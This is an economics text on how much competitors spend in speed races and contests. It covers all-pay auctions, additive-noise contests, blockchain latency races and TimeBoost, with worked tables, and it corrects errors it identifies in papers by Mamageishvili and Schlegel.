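Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, studied contenders who value the prize differently. They found that those with low valuations tend to stay out and total spending is low relative to the prize, so full dissipation depends on racers valuing the prize equally. Baye and colleagues rigorously proved Hillman and Riley's solution and corrected a claim that at most one active contender can bid zero with positive probability. With five equal racers, for instance, up to three can.

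These results were for linear costs. Siegel (2009) allowed almost any continuous cost function and worked out expected profits without first solving for the racers' strategies. Identical racers have zero expected profit in every equilibrium, including the asymmetric ones.

Identical racers must have equal expected profits. If one earned less than another, it could choose a speed just above the highest one its rival ever uses. It would then beat that rival for certain and beat everyone else at least as often as the rival does, at practically the same cost. A racer at or very near the slowest speed that anyone uses has almost no chance of winning, so it can't expect a profit. (Nor can it profit from a tie, since a racer with a real chance of winning a tie would go slightly faster to break it.) At least one racer therefore expects zero profit, which means they all do. Since somebody always wins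 the prize, their expected spending must add up to V.

Many races have an entry fee, so it matters whether racers can spend any amount, however small. Suppose that two firms compete for a 100-dollar prize, each must spend at least 20 dollars to take part, and nobody gets the prize if both stay out. In Hillman and Samet's solution, each firm stays out 20 percent of the time, so a rival that spends the minimum breaks even on average (0.2 × 100 = 20). Both stay out in 4 percent of races, so together the firms win 96 dollars on average and spend the same amount. As the number of racers grows very large, average total spending falls toward 80 dollars, the prize minus the minimum outlay. Expected profits are still zero, but total spending is less than the prize because sometimes nobody claims it.

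Hillman and Samet add that racers who dislike risk spend less than the prize in total. Strategies that only break even on average would expose them to large gains and losses without compensating them for the risk.

### Buying speed before a batch auction

Even in the batch auctions that Budish and colleagues proposed, a trader needs a fast enough connection to get its bid in before each batch closes. In *Transaction Ordering Auctions*, Schlegel (2023) models two blockchain traders who decide how much to spend on reducing latency, the delay before their messages arrive, without knowing what opportunities will come up.

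A batch lasts one unit of time, and one opportunity appears at a random moment during it. A trader with delay Δ can bid only if the opportunity appears at least Δ before the batch closes. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid. Being faster helps when the opportunity appears late enough that only the faster trader can bid. The cost of a connection, C(Δ), rises more and more steeply as the delay shrinks, and a delay of one whole batch costs nothing.

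Schlegel solves this game with the same indifference method and again finds a mixed equilibrium. The probability that a trader's delay is at most Δ is 3/2 + 3C′(Δ), where C′ is the negative slope of the cost curve. Schlegel concludes that the traders spend their entire expected auction profit on reducing latency, "independently of the cost function".

This would be true if both traders knew the opportunity was worth V to each of them. If both could bid, they would compete away the profit, so a trader would gain only when its rival missed the batch. Shortening a delay of Δ slightly would be worth V times the probability that the rival was slower than Δ. In equilibrium, this gain equals the extra cost at every delay the traders use. Since the slowest connection costs nothing and earns nothing, any faster connection they use earns just enough to cover its cost.

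In Schlegel's model, however, neither trader knows how much the opportunity is worth to the other. Each trader's value is a random number between 0 and 1, and even if both bids always arrived in time, each trader would expect to earn 1/6 from the auction. The zero-profit proof leaves out part of this income because it applies the mixed-strategy formula to delays longer than any the traders choose, where the formula gives probabilities above 1. With the cost function C(Δ) = 0.01·(1/Δ − 1), for example, each trader spends about 0.05 on latency and keeps about 0.095, or two thirds of its auction profit. Profit falls to zero only if even the first small cut in delay costs at least 1/6 per unit of time.

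Private values reduce dissipation in an all-pay auction too. In Schlegel's all-pay version, when both bids are sure to arrive, a trader who values the opportunity at v bids v²/2. The trader doesn't randomize, but the bid looks random to the rival. On average, the two traders together pay 1/3 for an opportunity worth 2/3 to the winner, so they compete away only half of its value.

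## How much do racers spend when random delays can change the order of arrival?

In an all-pay auction, a rival can beat any fixed speed by spending slightly more. If random delays can make a message arrive a little early or late, a slightly faster firm is only slightly more likely to win. Two firms may then stay at the same speed because neither gains by changing it, as long as the delays are large enough relative to the prize.

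Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen introduced such additive-noise contests in 1981 to study employees who compete for a reward, and Jack Hirshleifer applied the same idea to armies in 1989. Of these models, Mamageishvili and Schlegel's model of two blockchain traders fits speed races most directly.

### Two traders and a random delay

Each trader i chooses a speed sᵢ at a cost of C(sᵢ), and chance adds a random term εᵢ. Trader 1 wins if s₁ + ε₁ is greater than s₂ + ε₂, which means that its lead in speed outweighs any bad luck. Let F(x) be the probability that the difference between the two random terms is less than x. Trader 1 then wins with probability F(s₁ − s₂) and expects

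F(s₁ − s₂)·V − C(s₁).

Mamageishvili and Schlegel assume that the difference in luck is equally likely to help either trader and is more likely to be small than large. Equally fast traders therefore each win half the time, and a little extra speed helps most when the race is even. In an even race, a small gain in speed raises the chance of winning by about f(0) times the gain, where f(0) is the density introduced earlier. If the difference in luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, f(0) is about 0.4/σ. For example, if random delays change the gap between two messages by an amount with a standard deviation of 5 microseconds, a firm that becomes one microsecond faster than a previously equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 58 percent.

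Extra speed is worth buying until its cost equals what it adds to the expected prize. When both traders are equally fast, this means

C′(s) = f(0)·V,

where C′ is the cost of one more unit of speed. If C(s) = c·s^β with β above 1, then C′(s) = c·β·s^(β−1), and solving for s gives

speed = (f(0)·V/(c·β))^(1/(β−1)),

spending per racer = c·(f(0)·V/(c·β))^(β/(β−1)).

The table applies these formulas to β = 2, c = 1 and f(0) = 0.4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1. Each firm's speed is then 0.2·V and its spending is 0.04·V².

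| Prize V | Speed | Each firm spends | Rent dissipation | Each firm expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 1.50 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 80% | 1.00 |
| 12.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 100% | 0 |

We can check the second row by holding the rival's speed at 1. A firm that slows down to 0.5 wins 31 percent of the time and expects to gain 1.29, and one that speeds up to 1.5 expects to gain 1.21. Both are less than the 1.50 a firm expects to gain at speed 1.

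When the prize doubles from 5 to 10, spending quadruples. A one-unit lead is worth the same whether both firms are fast or both are slow, so only the rising cost of speed limits how fast they go. A larger prize can therefore make the firms poorer. In this example, their expected gain is highest at V = 6.25. Beyond that, each increase in the prize raises their spending by more than it raises their expected winnings.

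Less variable delays also raise spending. If σ falls by half, f(0) doubles, and at V = 2.5 each firm's spending rises from 0.25 to 1. But distributions with different standard deviations can lead to the same spending. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) compares two distributions for a racer's random term, one in which values near zero are the most likely and one in which values near the two extremes are. The second has three times the variance, but two racers make the same effort under both because f(0) is the same. To predict spending from data on delays, one would therefore have to estimate how often nearly equal messages arrive almost together, which can't be calculated from the variance alone.

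### How large can the prize be?

The formulas describe an equilibrium only if neither firm would rather give up. A firm that matches its rival wins half the time, so its spending must not exceed V/2:

c·(f(0)·V/(c·β))^(β/(β−1)) ≤ V/2.

The left side grows faster than V and the right side grows in proportion to V, so the condition must hold for small prizes and fail for large ones. Raising both sides to the power β − 1 gives

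c^(β−1)·(f(0)·V/(c·β))^β ≤ (V/2)^(β−1),

and dividing by V^(β−1) and rearranging gives

V ≤ 2c·(β/(2·f(0)))^β.

In the example, the limit is 2 × 2.5² = 12.5, as in the last row of the table.

Mamageishvili and Schlegel's paper has this inequality reversed. It says that firms invest what the formula predicts if V is at least 12.5, and nothing if V is lower. Both statements are wrong. At V = 20, the formula has each firm spend 16 for an even chance of winning 20, so each would lose 6 on average and would do better to spend nothing.

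Suppose V = 5 and both firms spend nothing, so each expects 2.50. If one of them chooses a speed of 1, it wins 84 percent of the time and expects 4.20 − 1 = 3.20. Even a speed of 0.1, which costs 0.01, adds about 0.20 to its expected prize. A small investment is profitable for any positive prize when C′(0) = 0, as it is for every β above 1, because the first bit of speed costs almost nothing and noticeably improves the odds. Zero investment by both firms is therefore never an equilibrium in this model.

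The version that Mamageishvili and Schlegel prepared for the Financial Cryptography conference in January 2024 repeats both errors. Schlegel's paper on transaction ordering auctions also cites the 2023 analysis without correcting it. The formula for spending is correct, but it holds only below the limit.

Zero investment can be an equilibrium if the first unit of speed has a real cost. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, studies armies whose costs are linear (β = 1). If each unit costs 1, neither side fights if both value victory at 1/f(0) or less, which is 2.5 in our example. Above that value, two equally motivated sides have no equilibrium in which each spends a fixed amount. Nothing slows the escalation, because each extra unit of effort costs the same and a lead of a given size is worth the same, however much both sides have already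 spent.

The limit of 12.5 is also slightly too high, because it assumes that a firm that gives up gets nothing. With bell-curve delays, a firm that barely invests still wins occasionally. At V = 12.5, a firm that chooses a speed of 0.16 against a rival's 2.5 wins about 1 percent of the time and expects to gain 0.09, while matching the rival yields nothing. The correct limit is a prize of about 12.3, where barely investing and matching the rival are equally good.

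### Beyond the limit

Above 12.3, a firm does best either to keep up with its rival or to invest almost nothing. A moderate speed costs a substantial amount and still leaves the firm too far behind to win often. As in the two-firm ratio contest with R above 2, no pair of fixed spending amounts is stable.

The firms therefore have to randomize. For β = 2 and bell-curve delays, there is an equilibrium in which each firm draws one of two speeds. Both speeds must earn the same on average, and a small change to either must not pay. Together, these requirements fix the gap between the two speeds at 2.27 for any prize. The rest follows from the size of the prize:

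| Prize V | Higher outlay | Lower outlay | Rent dissipation | Each firm expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.56 (91%) | 0.22 (9%) | 92% | 0.61 |
| 20 | 10.80 (81%) | 1.02 (19%) | 89% | 1.09 |
| 30 | 19.01 (70%) | 4.35 (30%) | 98% | 0.32 |

At V = 15, for instance, a firm usually spends 7.56 and occasionally almost nothing. If it spent 2.25 on an intermediate speed instead, it would expect to gain only 0.34.

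Just below the limit of 12.3, the firms spend 98 percent of the prize's value. That share falls once they start to randomize, because each firm sometimes spends almost nothing. Drugov and Ryvkin report a related result by John Morgan, Justin Tumlinson and Felix Vardy, who found that total effort is highest at the smallest amount of noise for which racers still choose a fixed effort. An organizer who wants as much effort as possible should therefore leave some noise in the contest.

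For prizes much above 30, an equilibrium needs more than two speeds. *Success in contests* (Levine and Mattozzi, 2021) proves that two racers with the same costs always have a symmetric equilibrium, though it may be mixed. With bell-curve noise and a smooth cost function such as s², racers in a mixed equilibrium use only a finite number of speeds. In the ratio contest, they use infinitely many amounts that crowd together near zero. Very small amounts can be useful in that contest because a racer that spends a cent is certain to beat a rival that spends nothing, whereas a cent makes almost no difference when random delays decide close races.

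### When the delays become very small

At β = 2, halving the delays has the same effect on rent dissipation as quadrupling the prize, because only the ratio V/(c·σ²) matters. The last table therefore also shows the effect of shrinking the delays while the prize stays the same. Dissipation falls from 98 percent to about 89 percent and then rises again.

Total spending approaches 100 percent of the prize's value as the noise disappears, as in the all-pay auction. Levine and Mattozzi show that, with bell-curve noise, the firms' random choices approach the all-pay solution, in which each firm is equally likely to spend any amount between zero and V. The firms still use a finite number of speeds, but these become so closely spaced that they are hard to distinguish from a continuous range. Che and Gale (2000), in *Difference-form contests and the robustness of all-pay auctions*, had earlier solved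 a contest of this kind for every degree of sensitivity to effort, assuming that all differences in luck within a certain range are equally likely. For more than two racers, *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* also finds that the equilibria share important properties with those of the all-pay auction when noise is very small.

Ewerhart (2017) gives conditions under which every equilibrium yields the same profits and average spending as the all-pay auction, but bell-curve delays don't meet them. However small these delays are, a firm that spends nothing sometimes wins, so its expected profit must be above zero. The all-pay auction is therefore a good approximation when delays are small, but not exact.

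An all-pay auction with three or more equal racers has infinitely many equilibria, and adding a little randomness is one way to choose among them. *Continuous Time Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) models racers who each work on a project whose quality tends to improve but also moves up and down at random. Each racer sees only its own progress and pays for as long as it continues. Whoever has the best project when all have stopped wins the prize. This contest has only one equilibrium outcome, which approaches the symmetric equilibrium of the all-pay auction as the randomness disappears. That supports forecasts in which equal racers behave alike. However, racers in this model can react to their own luck, whereas a trading firm has to buy its cable before it knows how random delays will affect its messages.

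Their contest also differs in that, with two racers and constant running costs, profits fall steadily as randomness decreases. The temporary recovery in the table above is therefore a feature of contests in which racers commit to a speed in advance, and counting on it in practice would be risky.

### Paying for a head start

Costs such as s² allow any speed, but real connections can't beat the speed of light. Mamageishvili and Schlegel also solved their model for a cost function with a firm upper limit, which comes from a proposal to sell time. Arbitrum, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum to offer lower fees, processed transactions in order of arrival, so traders had reason to spend money on fast connections. Mamageishvili, Kelkar and colleagues (2023), in *Buying Time*, proposed a rule called TimeBoost, under which traders could pay the blockchain's operator for a head start instead.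 (Arbitrum later adopted the auction for time priority that Capponi and Zhu study.)

A trader who attaches a bid b to a transaction gets a head start of

s = g·b/(b + c).

The operator subtracts this head start from the arrival time and processes the transaction with the lowest result first. Losers pay their bids too. A larger bid always increases the head start, but the head start never reaches g, so nobody can overtake a transaction that arrived g earlier. The operator therefore never has to wait longer than g before settling the order.

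Solving for the bid gives the cost of a head start:

C(s) = c·s/(g − s).

Half of the maximum head start costs c, 90 percent costs 9c, and 99 percent costs 99c. The cost elasticity, g/(g − s), is 1 for a tiny head start, 2 at half the maximum and 10 at 90 percent, and grows without bound as s approaches g. The same curve could roughly describe a race to build faster cables near the speed-of-light limit, with g as the most time money can save.

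If arrival times vary at random, the equilibrium condition C′(s) = f(0)·V becomes c·g/(g − s)² = f(0)·V. Solving it gives

head start = g − √(c·g/(f(0)·V)),

spending per trader = √(c·g·f(0)·V) − c.

For c = 1, g = 2 and f(0) = 0.4, the results are:

| Prize V | Head start | Each trader spends | Rent dissipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 3 | 30% |
| 80 | 1.75 | 7 | 18% |
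| 320 | 1.875 | 15 | 9% |

Spending triples when the prize V rises from 5 to 20, but only slightly more than doubles when V rises from 80 to 320. For large prizes, it grows roughly with the square root of V. At V = 5, the traders spend as much as they did with quadratic costs. At larger prizes, they are so close to the maximum head start that spending more adds almost nothing to it.

With this cost function, traders bid nothing for small prizes. The first unit of head start costs c/g, so bidding is profitable only if f(0)·V is greater than c/g. In the example, traders bid only if the prize is above 1.25.

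Very large prizes don't rule out an equilibrium with equal fixed bids here, because spending grows more slowly than V. Intermediate prizes can, if g is large compared with the random delays. With g = 10 instead of 2, each trader would spend more than half the prize under the formula for any V between 0.34 and 11.7, so no such equilibrium exists in that range. Mamageishvili and Schlegel state that an equilibrium exists for any c as long as g·f(0) is at most 4, but their own condition for a single race guarantees this only when g·f(0) is at most 2. They also write that bids rise with the standard deviation of the delays, but in their formula bids fall as it increases, as one would expect when luck matters more.

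Schlegel studies the opposite case, in which traders know each other's arrival times but not how much the opportunity is worth to the other. For simplicity, he assumes that the price of a head start is proportional to its length. If one trader's message arrives Δ earlier, neither trader bids for an opportunity of low value, and the faster one wins. For more valuable opportunities, the slower trader buys Δ more head start than a faster trader with the same valuation would. This cancels the speed advantage, so whoever values the opportunity more wins, though being faster still saves money.

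### Having to win two races

Mamageishvili and Schlegel developed their model to answer a question about blockchain design. A trader can exploit a price gap between two blockchains by buying on one and selling on the other, but profits only if both transactions arrive before the rival's. This requires winning two races if the blockchains have separate operators, but only one race, with a single message, if they share an operator.

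Suppose the random delays in the two races are independent and a trader chooses the same speed s in both. It wins both with probability F(s − s′)², where s′ is the rival's speed, and pays 2C(s). In equilibrium,

C′(s) = f(0)·V/2.

Winning one of the two races is useful only if the trader also wins the other, which happens half the time, so the incentive to be fast in each race is half as strong as in a single race. With quadratic costs, each trader therefore chooses half the speed and spends a quarter as much per race, or half as much in total. At V = 5, each spends 0.25 per race and 0.50 in total, compared with 1 for a single race.

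For other values of β above 1, total spending with two races is 2^(−1/(β−1)) times the spending with one, which is a quarter at β = 1.5 and 79 percent at β = 4. When costs rise steeply, speed responds little to the weaker incentive, so traders save less. More races reduce spending further. If a trader has to win three, the incentive in each is a quarter of what it is in a single race, and at β = 2 total spending falls to 3/16 of the spending with one race.

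Mamageishvili and Schlegel conclude that a shared operator leads to more wasteful investment in speed. That is correct for prizes below the limit, where separate races reduce spending, but half the time each trader wins one of the separate races and nobody can exploit the price gap. At V = 5, each trader expects to gain 0.75 with separate races and 1.50 with a shared operator. At β = 2, traders under either arrangement spend 40 percent of the prizes they collect.

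The result also holds only if traders pay separately for speed in each race. If a single investment, such as a faster source of price data, helped equally in both, its cost would be C(s) instead of 2C(s). The condition would again be C′(s) = f(0)·V, so traders would invest as much as in a single race, although they would collect the prize only half as often.

Under TimeBoost, traders can spend more on two races than on one. Each trader spends √(2·c·g·f(0)·V) − 2c in total on two races. In the example with g = 2, this total is 0.83 at V = 5, compared with 1 for a single race, and 3.66 at V = 20, compared with 3. Two races can cost more because, near the maximum head start, halving the incentive reduces spending per race by only about 30 percent, and the trader pays for both races.

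The operator keeps these bids, so higher spending is revenue instead of waste. If operators can choose c to maximize revenue, the two arrangements bring in the same amount, provided that the equilibrium exists in both, because two races with a given c bring in exactly as much as one race with twice that c.

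## Why do the models disagree about cost elasticity and the value of winning?

If the prize in a two-firm race rises by 10 percent and the cost of speed is c·s², each firm's spending rises by 10 percent in a ratio contest or an all-pay auction, but by 21 percent in an additive-noise contest. The models also differ in how a higher β affects spending. The table shows the results for two equal racers.

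| | Ratio contest | All-pay auction | Additive-noise contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending per racer | r·V/(4β) | V/2 on average | c·(f(0)·V/(c·β))^(β/(β−1)) |
| Value elasticity of spending | 1 | 1 | β/(β−1) |
| Value elasticity of speed | 1/β | 1/β | 1/(β−1) |
| Effect of a higher β on spending | Falls as 1/β | None | Depends on the size of the prize |

The ratio formulas hold for R up to 2. Above that, average spending is V/2 whatever β is, as in the all-pay auction. With r = 8, for example, raising β from 2 to 4 doesn't change average spending, but raising it above 4 reduces spending. The additive-noise formulas hold while the prize is small enough for both racers to choose a fixed speed. For larger prizes, spending can't keep growing faster than the prize, because spending already takes up most of the prize.

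### What one percent more speed is worth

All three models define β so that becoming one percent faster costs a firm β percent of its current spending. Their disagreement must therefore come from how much the extra speed earns.

In an even ratio contest with r = 1, one percent more speed raises a firm's chance of winning from 50 to 50.25 percent, however fast the two firms already are. With a prize of 100 dollars, that gain is worth 25 cents. At β = 2, one percent more speed costs the firm 2 percent more spending, so it stops at 12.50 dollars, where that increase is also 25 cents. If the prize doubles, the gain is worth 50 cents and spending doubles too.

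With additive noise, one percent of a high speed is a bigger step than one percent of a low speed, while the random delays stay the same size. One percent more speed raises the chance of winning by about f(0)·s percentage points. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

spending = f(0)·s·V/β.

A larger prize makes each percentage point in the chance of winning more valuable. It also makes the firms faster, so one percent more speed adds more percentage points. In the earlier example with quadratic costs, spending quadrupled when the prize rose from 5 to 10, because each point was worth twice as much and one percent more speed added 0.8 points instead of 0.4.

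Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, find the same pattern when a very large number of people compete for many prizes. With additive noise and quadratic costs, the share of the prizes' total value that contestants spend on competing grows in proportion to the value of each prize, whereas in a ratio contest with linear costs it stays constant. They add that the share passes 100 percent once the prize is large enough, but the formula no longer describes an equilibrium there, because contestants can stay out at no cost and would do so before that happened.

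In an all-pay auction, the cost function affects how fast the firms go but not how much they spend. *The effect of competition in contests* (2024) uses this to analyze all-pay contests with several prizes. It works out how a change in the prizes shifts spending, then converts spending into effort. Stiffer competition leaves average effort unchanged if costs are linear and lowers it if they are convex.

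### The ratio contest in logarithms

Since the ratio contest is an additive-noise contest in the logarithm of speed, the condition for additive noise should reproduce its result. Let z = ln(s). The cost of z is c·e^(βz), and its derivative is β·c·e^(βz), or β times current spending. The difference between the two Gumbel terms follows a logistic distribution, so racer 1 wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−r·(z₁ − z₂))). At z₁ = z₂ the slope of this curve is r/4, which takes the place of f(0). Marginal cost equals f(0)·V when

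β·spending = (r/4)·V,

which gives r·V/(4β), or R·V/4, as before.

*The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020) starts from multiplicative noise, in which a player's performance is effort times a random factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, whatever the distribution of the random factor. Spending is then g·V/β, where g is the density at zero of the difference between the logarithms of the two players' random factors. The value elasticity of 1 and the fall in spending as 1/β therefore follow from noise that grows in proportion to speed, and don't depend on the Gumbel distribution.

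The ratio contest with r = 1 involves a lot of luck. Spending is the same (g = 0.25) when luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.6 on the logarithmic scale, which means that luck routinely changes the two racers' relative performance by a factor of five. If the standard deviation were 0.1, or about 10 percent, g would be 4, which corresponds to r = 16. At β = 2, two racers would then use up practically the whole prize.

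Ryvkin and Drugov show that a ratio contest with linear costs leads to the same effort as an additive-noise contest with a cost of s²/2. The substitute cost gives the right effort, but the racers still pay s, so calculating their spending from s²/2 would wrongly give a value elasticity of 2 instead of 1.

Logarithms also help to prove that the calculated spending is a best response, and Fan and colleagues use them this way for contests on several fronts. In a single race, when a firm raises its spending by one percent, the value of a further one percent increase rises by at most R percent, while the cost of that further increase rises by one percent. If R is no greater than 1, profit therefore rises until spending reaches the calculated amount and falls beyond it.

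### Does a higher cost elasticity reduce spending?

Mamageishvili and Schlegel state that investment in speed falls as β rises. In their model this is only sometimes true. Taking the logarithm of the additive-noise formula and differentiating with respect to β shows that spending falls if

f(0)·V/c > β·e^(1−β),

and rises if the inequality points the other way. The right side is 0.74 at β = 2 and 0.41 at β = 3. Suppose f(0)·V/c is 0.1. Spending divided by c is then 0.0025 at β = 2 and about 0.006 at β = 3, more than twice as much. It peaks near β = 4.9.

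The cause is how β enters the cost function. One unit of speed costs c whatever β is, but raising β makes speeds above one unit more expensive and speeds below one unit cheaper. In the example, the firms choose a speed of 0.05 at β = 2, which costs 0.0025·c. At β = 3, the same speed costs only 0.000125·c. The inequality above holds exactly when the equilibrium speed is more than 1/e, or about 37 percent, of a unit.

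A unit of speed is arbitrary, however. Suppose two trading firms compete for 250 dollars, and random delays change the gap between their messages by about 100 microseconds, so f(0) is 0.004 per microsecond. In an even race, each microsecond saved is then worth about one dollar. Let the cost of saving s microseconds be one cent times s². Each firm saves 50 microseconds and spends 25 dollars. Measured in milliseconds, the same cost function is 10,000 dollars times s². An analyst who now wants to know what happens at β = 3 could keep the cent, keep the 10,000 dollars, or keep the cost of the 50 microseconds that the firms actually buy:

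| What stays fixed when β rises from 2 to 3 | Time saved (microseconds) | Each firm spends |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of saving 1 microsecond | 5.8 | $1.92 |
| Cost of saving 50 microseconds | 40.8 | $13.61 |
| Cost of saving 1 millisecond | 182.6 | $60.86 |

All three rows start from the same race, in which each firm spends 25 dollars. In the last row, f(0)·V/c is 0.1.

A meaningful comparison across values of β has to fix the cost of a particular real speed. The speed that racers currently choose seems the most natural one, and with that choice a higher β always reduces spending. If we instead fix the cost of the next microsecond at the current speed, the firms still save 50 microseconds, but their spending falls to 16.67 dollars, in proportion to 1/β as in the ratio contest.

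In the ratio contest and the all-pay auction, c has no effect on spending, so the unit matters for speed but not for spending. In the all-pay example with a prize of 100 dollars, raising β from 2 to 4 lowered the top speed from 10 to 3.2. With a prize of one cent, the same change would raise the top speed from 0.1 to 0.32.

### A rule for any cost function

A constant β is only an approximation, so it is useful to have a formula for additive noise that doesn't rely on it. The equilibrium condition is C′(s) = f(0)·V. If V rises by one percent, C′ has to rise by one percent as well, which requires a speed increase of 0.01·C′/C″, where C″ is the rate at which C′ grows. Each unit of that increase costs C′. Dividing by total cost gives

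value elasticity of spending = C′²/(C·C″).

When speed s costs c·s^β, a one percent rise in V raises each racer's spending by about β/(β − 1) percent, as long as both racers choose the same fixed speed. A one percent rise in f(0) has the same effect, because spending depends only on the product of f(0) and V.

The result holds whatever units or starting point are used to measure speed. But if the firm also pays a fixed fee that buys no speed, total spending responds less in percentage terms, because the fee raises C but not C′ or C″.

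If each further microsecond saved raises total cost by the same percentage, the elasticity of spending with respect to the prize is exactly 1. Spending in an additive-noise race with exponential costs therefore responds to the prize the same way it does in a ratio contest, as the conversion to logarithms implies.

When speed has a limit, the rule gives quite different answers from a constant β. TimeBoost's cost function, c·s/(g − s), has a cost elasticity of 2 at half the maximum head start g. At that point the rule gives a value elasticity of g/(2s) = 1, whereas β/(β − 1) with β = 2 gives 2. The difference arises because the cost elasticity rises as traders buy more, which holds back their spending. With the same costs, a two-player ratio contest requires s·C′(s) = r·V/4 and has a value elasticity of g/(g + s).

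| Speed as a share of the maximum | Ratio contest | Additive-noise contest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 5.00 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Near the limit, both elasticities approach one half. Racers can hardly get any faster, so it no longer matters much whether the noise grows with speed. The all-pay auction still has a value elasticity of 1.

### Signaling, where convexity makes no difference

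In economics, signaling means taking costly actions that show how able one is, such as earning a difficult degree. Frankel and Kartik calculate what share of the benefit of being seen as able is used up by signaling. Let b be the percentage rise in the benefit when a person's perceived ability rises by one percent, and k the percentage fall in the cost of a signal when actual ability rises by one percent. If both are constant, the share used up is b/(b + k). With b = k = 1, for example, signaling uses up half of the benefit.

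The convexity of costs does not appear in this formula. Suppose an exam becomes harder, so that a score of a takes a² units of effort instead of a. A student who would have spent 16 units of effort to score 16 now spends 16 to score 4. Scores are lower, but employers can still work out each student's ability, and everyone spends as much effort as before.

In one version of Frankel and Kartik's model, two candidates compete for one job, their abilities are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and k is 1. The candidates waste half of the benefit at any β. By contrast, two racers in a ratio contest with r = 1 use up half of the prize at β = 1 but only a quarter at β = 2.

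Frankel and Kartik compare their tournament to an all-pay auction because the highest signal is certain to win. In both models only the ranking matters, so players can respond to a new cost curve by choosing different speeds or scores that cost the same as the old ones. In a noisy race the odds depend on the size of the lead. A steeper cost curve makes a lead of a given size more expensive, and players can't offset this by adjusting their speeds in the same way. Making speed more costly can therefore reduce waste in a race where luck matters a lot, but it would do little in one that the fastest racer nearly always wins.

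### How to estimate β

The most direct way to estimate β is to compare the prices of connections with different speeds. β is the slope of log cost against log speed.

The cost elasticity, β, depends on how the analyst defines speed. Suppose a connection with a 16-millisecond round trip costs 10 dollars per price gap, and one with a 13-millisecond round trip costs 40. If speed is the inverse of travel time, the second connection is 23 percent faster and β is about 6.7. If speed is the time saved compared with a free connection that takes 18 milliseconds, the speeds are 2 and 5, and β is about 1.5. The right definition is the one under which the noise has the form the model assumes.

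*Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes the property that separates the two definitions. In a ratio contest, the chances of winning stay the same if everyone's effort is multiplied by the same number. In the logit contest, which has additive noise, they stay the same if everyone's effort rises by the same amount. Therefore, only a ratio contest needs a meaningful zero point for speed. In the additive case, estimating C, C′ and C″ directly is safer, and requires prices for at least three speeds.

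A second method uses the racers' response to a larger prize. If the prize rises by 10 percent and speed by 5 percent, β is 2 in a ratio contest or an all-pay auction, but 3 in an additive-noise contest. Spending data can distinguish these two cases, because spending should rise by 10 percent in the first and 15 percent in the second. Dividing the percentage rise in spending by the percentage rise in speed gives β in all three models. Spending alone can't identify β in a ratio contest, because it is proportional to the prize for any β and its level depends only on r/β. Estimating r would require separate data on speeds and wins.

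Jia and colleagues point out that researchers usually can't observe effort, so they use substitutes, such as the number of soldiers in a war, which introduces measurement error. Results can also influence effort. A basketball team that is certain of its place in the playoffs may stop trying, so a study by Jia left out games late in the season and games in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether players in a ratio contest follow equilibrium strategies, but the test assumes the cost function is known, so an analyst would have to estimate β first.

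If equal racers always choose the same speed, researchers can't learn from their results what a lead is worth. They need something that changes one racer's speed without affecting the race in any other way. Researchers on armed conflict have used rainfall for this purpose. It might work for trading races too, since heavy rain disrupts microwave links but not cables.

### Which model suits which race?

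Statisticians have found it very hard to tell contest models apart. Jia and colleagues cite a 1965 study in which a bell curve predicted three data sets considerably better than a logistic curve, and a 1966 study in which the logistic curve did better on all six data sets. A later survey concluded that a reliable test would need an unrealistic amount of data. But the choice between these curves hardly matters for predicting spending, because two curves with the same f(0) give the same equilibrium speed. It matters much more whether the noise grows with speed. One would test this by comparing races at different overall speeds to see whether a lead of 10 microseconds wins as often among fast firms as among slow ones.

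How a race works often indicates which model fits. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) studies a patent race in which the time a firm needs is a random factor divided by its effort. Doubling the effort halves both the average time and the typical deviation from it, so the ratio contest fits. The paper also discusses innovation contests in which a firm's effort determines how many random draws of ideas it gets, and the best idea wins. In these contests, as in Bitcoin mining, a firm's chance of winning is its share of all the attempts, so the ratio rule with r = 1 applies.

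A straighter cable between Chicago and New York shortens the journey but does not reduce random delays inside the exchange. These delays are as large for a fast firm as for a slow one, so additive noise fits better, with speed defined as time saved. Mamageishvili and Schlegel give an example with a different definition, where arrival time is 1/(s + ε). Doubling a firm's speed then also cuts the effect of a small random disturbance on its arrival time to a quarter, which seems unlikely for delays that arise at the exchange.

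Some races probably lie in between, with delays arising partly on the way and partly at the finish. If the noise grows by m percent when speed grows by one percent, the value elasticity of spending is β/(β − 1 + m), provided the noise is symmetric and both racers choose the same fixed speed. At β = 2, this elasticity falls from 2 for noise of a fixed size (m = 0) to 1.33 at m = 0.5 and 1 for fully proportional noise (m = 1).

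When the random delays are small compared with the leads the prize makes worth paying for, the all-pay auction is a fairly good approximation, and total spending depends little on the exact values of β and f(0).

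## What happens when losers get part of their money back?

A losing racer doesn't always lose everything it spent. A laboratory that loses a patent race may be able to reuse its equipment, or an insurer may cover some of its costs. On some blockchains, a trader can make a transaction check whether the price gap still exists and stop if it has closed. Mamageishvili and Schlegel note that the check makes every attempt slightly more expensive but saves a large part of the fee when the trader comes second.

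Refunding part of what losers spend makes speed cheaper, because a racer may get some of the money back, but it also makes winning less attractive, because the winner gives up the refund.

Suppose our two trading firms each commit 25 dollars to a race for 100 dollars, and the loser now gets back 10 percent of what it committed. An extra dollar then costs a firm 95 cents on average, since it loses half the time and recovers 10 cents when it does. Winning instead of losing is now worth 97.50 dollars, because the winner gives up a refund of 2.50. The cost of an extra dollar has fallen by 5 percent and the reward for winning by only 2.5 percent, so both firms commit more.

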